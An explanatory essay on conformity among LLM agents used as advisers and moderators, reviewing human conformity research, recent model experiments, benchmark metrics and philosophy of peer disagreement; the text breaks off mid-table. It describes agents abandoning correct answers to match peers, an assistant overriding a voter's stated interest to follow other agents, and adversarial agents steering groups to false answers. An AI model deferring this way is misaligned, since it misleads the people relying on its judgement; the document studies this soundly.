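# Ethical risks of AI agents that defer to group opinion when they advise on votes, policy and content moderation

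## AI advisers that work in groups, and why agreement among them can mislead

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in response to a request. An agent, here, is a language model set up to carry out a task with some independence. It reads the material, may look things up, and returns a judgement, a recommendation or a vote. Researchers and companies have proposed agents as policy analysts, as moderators of online posts and as advisers to voters and executives. They often propose using several agents instead of one because different agents may not make the same mistakes.

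Agreement among agents is a weaker reason to trust their answer when they can see each other's answers. An agent tends to shift its answer towards those it has seen, which researchers call conformity, a term borrowed from the psychology of human groups. The other participants are the agent's peers, whether they are live agents, people or text that an experimenter wrote. The agent's solo judgement is the answer it gives before it sees any of theirs.

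### Three ways to group agents

In a panel, several agents answer the same question and a rule, usually a majority vote, turns their answers into one verdict. In an invented example, a nurse posts the text of a threat that a patient's relative sent her, to show what her job is like. The platform's filter flags the post as abuse, five agents each mark it "remove" or "keep", and three votes for removal take it down. If each agent reads only the post, the count reflects five separate readings. But if the agents also see on their form that earlier reviewers found the post abusive, they may all follow that judgment, so the count may reflect only one reading.

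Agents can also discuss a question and give a single answer. Suppose a city's housing office wants a memo on whether to cap holiday lets. Four agents write drafts, read one another's and revise. In the first round, one agent objects that the rent figures come from a year when the city hosted a world's fair. By the third round, the objection has disappeared, and the memo recommends the cap with no caveats.

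In the remaining arrangement, one agent consults others and reports to a person. Suppose a voter tells her assistant that she wants to keep her water bill low, and asks how to vote on a bond for a new reservoir. On its own, the assistant would recommend "no". It consults three other agents, which all favour the bond but have no information about her water bill. The assistant adopts their view and tells her that four agents recommend "yes", without taking her water bill into account.

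Real products mix these forms. Model Council, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot, runs the same question through a GPT agent and a Claude agent at the same time, keeps both reports in full, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Because the agents work in parallel, neither can conform to the other's answer, though both may still make the same mistake for other reasons.

If three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, they are right about 98 per cent of the time when all three agree. If two of them copy the first instead, all three always agree but are right only 80 per cent of the time. A person who sees only that all three agree cannot tell whether they answered independently.

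### Asch's lines

Many experiments on conformity in agents copy a design from the 1950s. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) described groups of seven to nine male college students who said aloud, one after another, which of three lines on a card matched a standard line on a second card. The task was easy because the wrong lines differed from the standard by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the students were working with the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on twelve of the eighteen rounds. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer before he spoke.

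People who match lines by length on their own err less than 1 per cent of the time. When the rest of the group chose a wrong line, Asch's 123 subjects went along with it in 36.8 per cent of their choices. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and a few nearly always did. A single opponent had almost no effect (3.6 per cent errors), but errors rose to 13.6 per cent with two opponents and 31.8 per cent with three. Larger majorities added little.

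Having an ally affected subjects' accuracy far more than facing extra opponents did. When one other person in the room answered correctly, subjects erred only a quarter as often. In one variant, errors fell to 9 per cent even though the lone dissenter picked a worse line than the majority did.

The result has held up, though at a somewhat lower level. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line-judging experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent. When they asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, they found a conformity rate of 38 per cent, which is more relevant to advice on votes and policy than the line-judging results.

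In Asch's experiments, people conformed much less when they had one ally who broke with the group, but designers cannot count on one dissenting agent to have the same effect on other AI agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer, with labels that placed each peer in the model's own group or in another. The models adopted their own group's wrong answer in 16.7 per cent of trials, and in 16.4 per cent when a correct ally from that group was added. An earlier paper, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), did find something like Asch's effect. When one peer gave a different wrong answer, conformity fell clearly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but much less in two other small models that had conformed little to begin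 with.

### Following others as evidence, and following them for acceptance

When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had concluded that the group was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, turned this difference into two concepts. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads them to conform to what others expect, for example to win approval or escape ridicule. The two usually occur together, but a person may say what others expect without believing it, or believe an opponent she has no wish to please.

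To separate the effect of social pressure from the use of others' answers as information, Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task on 101 students under different degrees of social pressure. Subjects who sat face to face with the group made on average 7.1 errors in the group's direction over two series of eighteen rounds. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.9. Deutsch and Gerard took the errors that remained as a sign that subjects were using the others' answers as information, though they admitted that many subjects had not realised how anonymous they were. When the most accurate groups could win theatre tickets, which gave the strangers a shared goal, errors rose to 12.5, even though a wrong answer now hurt the whole group. Errors fell to 1.4 when anonymous subjects first committed to their own answer by writing it on a signed sheet that they would hand in.

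Deutsch and Gerard remarked that informational influence could come from a measuring or computing machine as well as from a person. Normative influence is harder to apply to an AI agent, which has no social standing to lose. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) use both terms for their test conditions but add that they do not mean to claim that a model experiences social pressure. That caution seems right. The distinction between the two kinds of influence is still useful because it shows that an agent that changes its answer has not necessarily done something wrong. Peers sometimes know better, and an agent that treats their answers as evidence and weighs them properly is doing its job.

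The related term groupthink comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who argued in the 1970s that close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they suppress critical inquiry. One of his examples was the failed Bay of Pigs landing, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The evidence for his model is mixed. Simply Psychology, a reference site, notes that an analysis of the Challenger disaster found several symptoms of groupthink without the cohesiveness that was supposed to produce them.

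### The worry, set out as an argument

In January 2025, Weng, Chen and Wang warned in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* that herding could make the judgements of AI agents working in groups unreliable on voting, policy recommendations and ethical decisions. They observed that developers were considering such groups for public policy analysis, social platform moderation and even governance. Their own experiments used multiple-choice reasoning questions, so extending the results to ballots and policies was conjecture. They called conformity a double-edged sword, since a group that has to reach a common decision needs members who are willing to change their positions.

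The worry is easier to examine as a chain of claims:

1. Agents conform.
2. Their conformity does not track who is right.
3. Combining their answers does not repair this.
4. People rely on the combined result.
5. Some people are harmed by it.

The conclusion would be much weaker if any step in the argument failed. For instance, conformity would be a benefit if agents moved only towards peers who were right.

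The claim that agents conform has the firmest support, and it holds for recent models. In 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 generations. They had each model fill the blank in a sentence a hundred times to see which words it produced most often. Then they offered it a choice between two words and told it, falsely, that other participants had all picked the one it favoured less. If the model had also produced that word unprompted, the word's share of the choices rose by 22 percentage points with one reported participant and by 49 points with ten. If the model had never produced the word, the rise with ten participants was 30 points for words close in meaning to its favourite and zero for words far in meaning. Current models therefore conform only when the group's answer is already plausible to them, and many questions of policy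 and ethics have several plausible answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could exploit this by leading a model away from its view in small, plausible steps.

It is less clear whether models conform more when the majority is right. Zhu and colleagues found that the small models of 2024 moved towards the majority whether or not their first answer had been correct, but moved more when they had been unsure. The second finding is mildly reassuring, since an unsure agent has more to learn from its peers. An experiment by Soffer and colleagues is less reassuring. In one condition, they told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue", a meaningless label, and showed it the same kind of unanimous wrong answer from peers in Group Blue or Group Green. The models adopted the wrong answer in 16.4 per cent of trials when it came from Blue and in 4.2 per cent when it came from Green.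 Both groups were equally wrong, so accuracy cannot explain the gap. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, the rate fell to 8.0 per cent for Blue and stayed low for Green, at 4.8 per cent, so the gap narrowed considerably but did not close.

AI agents can reach full agreement even when neither option is correct. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which fifty agents each started with one of two arbitrary letters and could see every other agent's letter. Nobody told them to agree. Groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, both now older models, reached unanimous agreement every time.

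Majority voting can correct errors when models err on different items, because the majority then outvotes the models that are wrong. Hu and Qu (2026) found in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* that a panel of six small and mid-sized open-weight models beat its average member at recognising harmless content. But when all six saw the same message with a wrong label, the panel flagged every harmless item as unsafe. Mixing models from different companies may help less than hoped, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between model judges from different providers as between those from the same provider.

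*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. People relied on the advisers too much when they mostly agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Small panels still made people more accurate than one adviser did, so relying on the advisers was not in itself a mistake. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 per cent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. People might rely on full agents either more or less than they did on these models.

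Advice on how to interpret agreement among AI advisers is sometimes inconsistent. *Why consensus is not verification* (Engelland, 2026), an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, warns executives that AI models often share blind spots and that their agreement does not make them right. A few paragraphs later, it calls agreement among AI advisers "your green light". In content moderation, there may be no user to warn, because a platform can let an AI panel's verdict take effect automatically.

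Experiments with line lengths or missing words cannot establish that deferring to the group causes harm. That depends on what the verdict is for, which way the errors run and whether anyone can appeal. The nurse has her post removed and may lose her account. The voter may cast a ballot against the one thing she said she wanted. The housing office is a harder case, because the cap on holiday lets might still be good policy. Even then, the officials would have received one line of reasoning that looked like four, and defended it to the public with more confidence than they had grounds for.

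## What counts as deferring to the group, and how it is measured

In the housing office, one agent objected to the rent figures in the first round and had dropped the objection by the third. It may have deferred to the others, but it may also have checked the figures and found them usable, or the later draft may have differed by chance, since a language model rarely writes the same thing twice. To call the change conformity, an observer needs to know that the agent had its own answer, that its peers gave a different one, and that the agent switched to theirs because they gave it.

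It is hard to establish that an agent gave an answer because its peers did. A transcript can't show this, so experimenters put the same question to the same agent with and without the peers' answers and compare the results. Even then, it may be unclear which part of the added text changed the agent's answer. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the format of a group conversation was enough to reduce Llama 3 8B's accuracy by having the peers give assorted wrong answers. Accuracy hardly changed as more peers joined, but it fell clearly when they all gave the same wrong answer.

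Researchers also differ in what they count as a switch. Soffer and colleagues count a trial only if the model switches from its solo answer to the wrong option the peers chose. By that count, their twelve models conformed to seven unlabelled peers in 13.3 per cent of trials, and in 6.7 per cent when the models reasoned in writing first. Others count every change from a right answer to a wrong one (a harmful revision), even if no peer gave that wrong answer. This looser count includes agents that the peers merely confused, so it gives a higher figure for the same behaviour.

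A model's solo judgement can also vary. It may answer "yes" now and "no" a minute later, so asking each question once can't distinguish an answer that conformed to the group from one that would have changed anyway. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou therefore compared a hundred choices made alone with a hundred made with the group's answer in view. When the group had ten reported participants, the shift between two words that the model had often used itself ranged from 33 percentage points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

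### Sycophancy, authority and coordination

Sycophancy is agreement with the user's stated view or wishes. The assistant that advised on the reservoir bond did nearly the opposite when it went against the voter's stated wishes to match three other agents. Because sycophancy and conformity can pull an agent in opposite directions, a low score on a sycophancy test is weak evidence about conformity.

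Obedience to a claimed authority depends on one speaker's rank, whereas conformity depends on how many speakers agree. Both can be at work when a peer has a title. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, separated them using six scripted peers and four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When three peers gave the correct answer and the other three gave different wrong ones, the models abandoned a correct answer in 15.6 per cent of cases. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised this to 20.6 per cent. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer and none had a title, it rose to 62.9 per cent. In these models, agreement had a much larger effect than rank. Ko, Shin and colleagues, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, treat conformity, perceived expertise, the influence of a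 dominant speaker and rhetorical persuasion as four separate phenomena.

Sometimes an agent's only task is to match the others. If several agents keep one set of records, it matters little whether they write the day or the month first, as long as they all do the same. The fifty letter-choosing agents that Dolan described were in much the same position, and gave up no judgement by converging. Matching the others becomes a risk when each agent could have judged the question for itself.

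### Agreement without contact, and persuasion by reasons

Suppose six agents read the nurse's post without communicating, and all mark it "remove". They have not conformed to one another, since none saw another's answer. They may run on the same model and all mistake a quoted threat for a real one. This is monoculture, and it can make a vote as misleading as conformity can, but hiding the agents' answers from one another would not fix it. If their forms included the earlier reviewers' verdict, however, each agent may have conformed to those reviewers. Running the panel again without the verdict would show whether it changed the agents' answers.

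A change of mind is harder to classify when a peer has given a good reason for it. For example, a housing agent might stop recommending the cap after a peer points out that the city's register counts some flats twice. If the agent would also have changed its mind after reading this in a footnote, it is not conforming to the group. To find out, an experimenter would have to show the agent the reason without saying who holds it, and separately show how many peers hold the view without giving the reason. In a live discussion, the agent receives both at once. A bad argument can also persuade an agent, but then the fault lies in how the agent weighs arguments.

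### Being asked twice, and being told by nobody

Some agents change a correct answer just because someone asks again. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured how often this happens, using six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. When asked to double-check, the models lost 10.3 per cent of their correct answers. When given six lines of neutral reminders, such as an instruction to review the question carefully, they lost 19.7 per cent. A study that reports a conformity rate of 15 or 20 per cent without such a baseline may therefore have measured little more than the effect of prompting a model to reconsider. In their experiments on moderation panels, Hu and Qu used silent peers as the equivalent control.

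Their next step is more troubling for the whole idea of conformity in agents. They inserted six lines saying that the answer was a certain wrong option, and attributed those lines to nobody:

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
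| A wrong answer from six numbered persons | 57.4% |
| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect appeared even when the answer was not attributed to a peer, and adding a bare label such as "Person 1" slightly reduced it. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, one unattributed line overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers, compared with 51.3 per cent for one named speaker. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence, and treat repetitions as if they were further evidence.

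This result undermines social pressure as the explanation for conformity, but peers still cause agents to change their answers. In a working panel, the agent sees the wrong answer only because a peer wrote it, and without that peer it would keep its own view. The nurse loses her post whether or not social pressure is the cause. The result also suggests that removing the reviewers' names while leaving their verdicts on the form would protect her very little. The models were small and the exchanges short, so the exact proportions may not carry over to current systems.

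### BenchForm

BenchForm, a test that Weng and colleagues published in January 2025, measures how agents respond to one round of peer answers and to a longer history with the same peers. Its 3,299 multiple-choice questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They cover thirteen kinds of task, from tracking shuffled objects to spotting sarcasm. Weng and colleagues tested eleven models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, of which the most capable were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

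Each agent answered under five protocols. In all but the first, six scripted peers spoke before it and all gave the same answer.

- **Raw:** the agent answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** the peers give the correct answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers give a wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers are right in five earlier rounds on other questions, then wrong in the final round.
- **Doubt:** the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds, then right in the final round.

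Nobody tells the agent which earlier answers were correct, so it has to judge the peers' record for itself. The conformity rate (CR) for a protocol P is a share of the questions that the agent got right alone:

CR(P) = (number right alone but wrong under P) ÷ (number right alone)

If an agent gets 200 questions right alone and then misses 47 of those under Wrong Guidance, its rate is 23.5 per cent. For Correct Guidance the formula runs the other way and gives the share of initially wrong answers that became right. The independence rate (IR) is the share of correct solo answers that survive both of the longer protocols:

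IR = (number right alone, under Trust and under Doubt) ÷ (number right alone)

For the largest model in each of five series, the conformity rates were as follows.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
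| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The rise from 23.5 to 31.3 per cent is consistent with the idea that a good record makes peers more persuasive, though GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B account for most of it and Gemma 2 went the other way. The highest average, 47.2 per cent, is for the Doubt protocol and measures the reverse of conformity. Weng and colleagues group Doubt with the protocols meant to mislead the agent, but in its final round all six peers give the correct answer, so an agent that followed them would have a rate of zero. The figure therefore shows how often agents wrongly rejected the group's answer on questions they could answer correctly alone. This failure is serious for a panel whose members have made mistakes before.

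The results for Qwen2 7B show that a single label for all these rates can be misleading. Under Wrong Guidance, the model gave wrong answers to 95.3 per cent of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. Under Doubt the figure was only 27.5 per cent, one of the lowest, but an agent that always follows the group would also do well there because the group is right.

The independence rate has the same problem. An answer counts only if it stays correct under Doubt, so an agent's independence rate can never exceed 100 per cent minus its conformity rate under Doubt. Llama 3 70B could therefore score at most 30.1 per cent, and it scored 28.6. Qwen2 7B scored 19.6 per cent, but its limit came from Trust, under which it lost 79.4 per cent of its correct answers. Both models scored low, Llama for distrusting peers who were right and Qwen2 for trusting peers who were wrong. Weng and colleagues found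 that larger models within a series had higher independence rates, which is encouraging, but the rate alone cannot show which of the two faults became less common.

The Wrong Guidance average is the closest of the three to conformity as defined here. It is still a loose measure, because it includes wrong answers that no peer gave and errors that the model would have made anyway. Llama 3.1 405B's rate is 10.0 per cent, and it is hard to say how much of that the peers caused.

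### Pictures that a model reads perfectly alone

One way to deal with such slips is to use only questions that the agent always answers correctly on its own. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) did this with simple images in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*. Twelve open-weight models had to say which of two lines matched a reference line, which of two squares matched a reference colour, or which of two boxes held the same number of dots as a third. The researchers kept only the images for which a model, on its own, put all its probability on the correct letter. Two of the smaller models never did so on lines or dots, so they took only the colour test.

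The prompt then listed the replies of up to ten earlier participants, all wrong, in phrases such as "I'm going with B". In every model, the probability of the wrong letter rose with the number of replies. In a few large models it levelled off after three or four replies, as it does with people. In most it kept rising, and in some it came close to 100%, even for an answer that had no weight when the model was asked without the replies.

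Bellina and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B conformed much less when one reply in five was correct, and hardly at all when the replies were evenly split. But Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's own group made no difference. The results may differ because the peers in Soffer's study carried group labels, or because its tasks often had more than two options. In Bellina's study, Qwen2.5 32B also conformed more as the two colours became harder to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Models' confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues had found that unsure models conform more, but their questions included some on which the models were far from certain, whereas every model in Bellina's study was right about every image.

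Models also conformed more to participants labelled "scientists" or "judges" than to unlabelled ones, and less to those labelled "kids" or "chatbots". The speaker therefore has some influence, even if Hu and Qu are right that most of the effect remains without one. Whether agents discount other agents is unsettled. When Soffer and colleagues told models that they were AI assistants, the models adopted wrong answers from other AI assistants in 17.4 per cent of trials and from humans in 11.8 per cent. Reminding a model that it is an AI may be enough to reverse any discounting of other agents, which the designer of a panel could easily overlook.

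### Changing the vote without changing the view

An agent may vote with its peers in public but give its own answer in private. This counts as conformity for a panel, because the panel tallies the public vote. The private answer also matters when judging whether a secret ballot would help.

In April 2026, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* with a question that has no correct answer. Each of six models played one member of a twenty-person meeting choosing whether to display a banana or an apple. The researchers gave the agent a private preference for one fruit and told it that some colleagues preferred the other. They then varied one sentence of the prompt, telling the agent either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote. They ran each version 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any bias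 toward one of them.

When four colleagues disagreed with the agent, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed them more often if the vote was public. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the public vote, but conformed much more when the prompt also said that the vote would affect its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform under any condition. The other five models also conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room and noted its lighting and wall colour, which suggested that they were better informed.

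Making the ballot public adds no information about the fruit, so better information cannot explain the extra conformity. It looks like the normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard described in people. Bellina and colleagues similarly found, using images, that most models conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see the answer. In the fruit test, however, the prompt assigned the "private preference", so the solo judgement is missing, and the result may show how a model predicts a person with that preference would behave in a meeting. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports public conformity of 64 to 94 per cent in eight models, in groups of twenty where the experimenters had assigned sixteen agents a private objection to the group's norm. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) avoids the problem by recording each agent's own private decision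 before it sees any ambiguous public signals from its peers.

Private answers can also shift further than public ones. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for sixteen rounds. After each round, every ordinary agent also gave its answer in a separate call that the others could not see. When three of the ten were adversaries pushing a false answer, the ordinary agents gave that answer privately in 51.6 per cent of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 per cent. In many of the other public turns, they hedged or talked about something else. The agents moved to an answer because peers had given it, but those peers were a minority, so this is not yielding to a majority in Asch's sense. A moderator who read only the discussion would have missed most of the change. A secret ballot would have revealed it, but would also have produced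 more votes for the false answer.

### What a scripted majority leaves out

Experiments with scripted peers measure what an agent does when everyone around it is wrong in the same way, but not how often that happens. In the discussions that Huang and colleagues ran without an adversary, only 0.6 per cent of agents ended on the false answer. They had chosen questions on which that answer was rare to begin with, so the figure is little evidence about errors that all the agents share. Still, it illustrates that the high rates elsewhere depend on a majority that the experimenter supplied.

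The peers in these tests also tend to give answers without reasons. Qu and colleagues point out that such answers may be enough to make an agent doubt itself but not enough to help it solve a problem it got wrong. Real policy agents would exchange arguments, which could make them easier or harder to mislead. The tests also have no real consequences. A sentence about a performance review changed GPT-5.1's answers, but no review followed, and the answers didn't affect anyone's account or vote.

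Small choices in the set-up can affect measured conformity more than the choice of model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted peers contradict an agent on factual questions. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 per cent of the questions when its own earlier answer was still in view and on 89 per cent when the researchers hid it, so any single conformity rate for that model would mean very little.

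An agent's motive for changing its answer is the hardest thing to determine, and asking the agent does not settle it. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 cases in which they had changed their answers under one of the protocols. Llama 3 70B's responses acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in 7 of 260. Both models went through the same protocols, so the gap may reflect how each model describes its own behavior more than why it changed its answers.

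Ni and Zou tested what agents retain internally when they give in to their peers. They asked for facts that take two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to get to "Spain", a word that nobody in the conversation writes. The peers all said "Rome". Ni and Zou then used a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words the model is close to producing. Among agents that had given in, the correct, unspoken country appeared in the top hundred words more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, by 22 and 24 points in two other models, and by only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the first three models, the country behind the peers' answer also appeared. Ni and Zou call the continued presence of the correct country dissent, but they say the agent retains a premise, not a belief. An agent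 that holds both "Spain" and "Italy" while it answers "Rome" may be hiding its real view, or it may not have a single view.

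## When an agent should follow the group

The housing agent should drop its objection if its three colleagues have each looked up the year of the rent figures and found that it was an ordinary year. Deferring is sometimes right, so the ethical complaint has to be that agents defer without considering how reliable the others are on the question or whether they worked it out separately.

### Six peers against one

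Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question, and six peers all give the opposite answer. On questions of this kind, the agent is right 80 per cent of the time and each peer is right 70 per cent of the time. Assume that "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, that these accuracy rates are the same whichever answer is true, and that the agent's errors are unrelated to the peers' errors.

The agent's own record gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in favour of its answer. A peer is 70/30, or 7/3, times as likely to disagree with the agent when the agent is wrong as when it is right. If the six judged independently, these factors multiply:

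odds against the agent = (7/3)⁶ ÷ 4 ≈ 161 ÷ 4 ≈ 40 to 1

The agent should switch to the group's answer, even though it is a better judge than any of the six. Two independent peers disagreeing with it would have been enough to justify the switch, since that would leave its own answer with a 42 per cent chance of being right.

Now suppose that five of the peers copied the first. The agent sees the same six answers as before, but they reflect only one judgement against its own. The odds are 4 ÷ (7/3), or about 1.7 to 1, in the agent's favour. Its answer is still about 63 per cent likely to be right, so it should keep it.

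Usually the agent will not know whether its peers worked independently or copied. Suppose that, before seeing the answers, it gives a 10 per cent chance that five peers will copy the first and a 90 per cent chance that all six will work alone. If all six then agree on a different answer from the agent's, the odds against the agent are about 1.4 to 1, compared with 40 to 1 if the peers were certain to have worked alone. The odds fall because unanimity is evidence of copying. Copiers always agree, while six independent peers of this quality agree completely only about 12 per cent of the time. If the agent's initial estimate of the chance of copying is above about 19 per cent, it should keep its own answer.

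### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call a simpler version of this problem peer disagreement. Two people with the same evidence and equal competence reach opposite conclusions, and each has to decide what to believe after learning that the other disagrees. Philosophers call two such people "epistemic peers", but an agent's peers may be better or worse judges than it is.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal-weight view, on which you should give an equal's conclusion the same weight as your own. In his example, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right whenever you disagreed. After enough disagreements, you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, just from comparing your verdicts with your friend's. Elga considers this absurd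 and concludes that you should be 50 per cent confident in each disagreement.

Under this view, you may still dismiss a ridiculous answer. In Elga's full statement of it, your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right in a disagreement that arose in these circumstances. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first may dismiss the second's answer, because answers that look insane are usually wrong. The same rule covers advisers who are better or worse than you.

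Elga also deals with an adviser whose judgement you trust completely but who lacks something you know. You should then adopt the opinion the adviser would have if she knew it too:

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim in question and X is your extra information. The assistant that advised on the reservoir bond broke this rule. It should have asked what the three agents would recommend to a voter who wanted a low water bill, instead of adopting their general recommendation.

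Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have compared opinions. Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and a peer who has misread the evidence gives it 0.8. On the equal-weight view, you should both move to 0.5, although only your peer made a mistake. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet and settle on 0.8, which is reasonable on the equal-weight view despite their shared error.

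Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and people's opinions about it. He gives the example of a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one by one, and each independently judges it unsound. The proof is correct, but she should become less confident because she knows she can make mistakes. The proof is still evidence, and it should count for a lot when only one colleague doubts it. As more people judge independently, their opinions matter more and the original evidence matters less, until Kelly's advice is nearly the same as Elga's.

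Kelly also answers the argument from the horse races. He thinks how confident you should be depends on the evidence in each disagreement, so he never said that you should be 70 per cent confident in all of them. Elga had already replied to views of this kind that it would be absurd to conclude from disagreements alone that you were the better judge, even if you were.

The equal-weight view has other difficulties. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does seems bound to become less confident in it. Reactions since have been largely negative, according to *More Hope for Conciliationism*. Assuming that it knows better than its peers is a poor alternative for an agent, and Kelly's position seems a more useful guide. If a moderation agent has found the sentence showing that the nurse was quoting a threat, it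 is more likely to be right about that post than its average accuracy suggests. The 80 per cent figure in the calculation should then be higher, and it should take more disagreeing peers to change the agent's judgment.

Political questions are difficult for both positions because people rarely agree on who counts as an equal. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most related questions. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions too, she does not regard Beth as an equal on this subject and need not give her view equal weight. Elga accepts that in practice this means deferring most to advisers who already share your views on related matters. People then do not have to suspend judgement on everything controversial, but the rule would be awkward for a policy agent that is supposed to serve a whole city.

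### Whether a copied opinion adds anything

Elga and Kelly agree that the number of people who share an opinion matters much less when they did not form it independently. Elga holds that the views of 99 equals should swamp one person's, but only if they assessed the question independently. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that Harvard-trained ones mostly rejected. Students on both sides had largely adopted their teachers' views. Kelly notes that a student may well be more reliable for believing the teacher, but the student's belief adds no further evidence to the teacher's. Similarly, when weak agents on a panel copy a strong one, each can become more accurate while the vote count becomes less informative.

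The philosopher Jennifer Lackey disputed this in 2013, and Barnett sets out her argument and tries to answer it in *Belief Dependence*. Suppose that in a logic exam Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. An outsider can learn something from Chad's agreement if he checked Beth's working, or copied her because he had reason to think her reliable, even though it seems obvious that his answer should not count. If he copied blindly, Lackey says, he was not forming his belief rationally and so was never Beth's equal. On her account, this explains why his opinion is worthless, without any special rule about dependence.

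Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from their strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges one chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An outsider should think the two equally likely, because the millions of verdicts all come from one method. On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty once you knew the first.

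The people who watched the strut had not copied one another, so the case fits a panel whose agents all run on one model. Those agents' answers vary by chance, so they can't be predicted perfectly from each other, but a fifth vote from the same model may add very little.

Lackey's point also holds. Suppose one peer disagrees with the agent from the earlier example, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A second peer reads the first one's answer, always endorses it when it is right, and catches half of its errors. That endorsement doubles the odds that the first peer is right. The odds are now about 1.2 to 1 against the agent's own answer, so it should switch. A follower's vote is therefore evidence to the extent that the follower would have refused to endorse a wrong answer. A test with planted errors could measure how often followers refuse, which can't be learned from a log of who saw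 whose answer.

### Whether models follow the right peers

An agent rarely knows how reliable its peers are, but it can compare their answer with the question. If it does this well, right answers should persuade it more often than wrong ones. The June 2026 experiment by Qu and colleagues tested this with 2,500 questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, science exams and common misconceptions. Each of the four models answered alone, then read the six scripted answers and answered again with its first answer still in view. The baseline was the mixed condition, in which three peers were right and the other three disagreed among themselves.

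| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision: correct answers lost | 15.6% | 62.9% (all wrong) |
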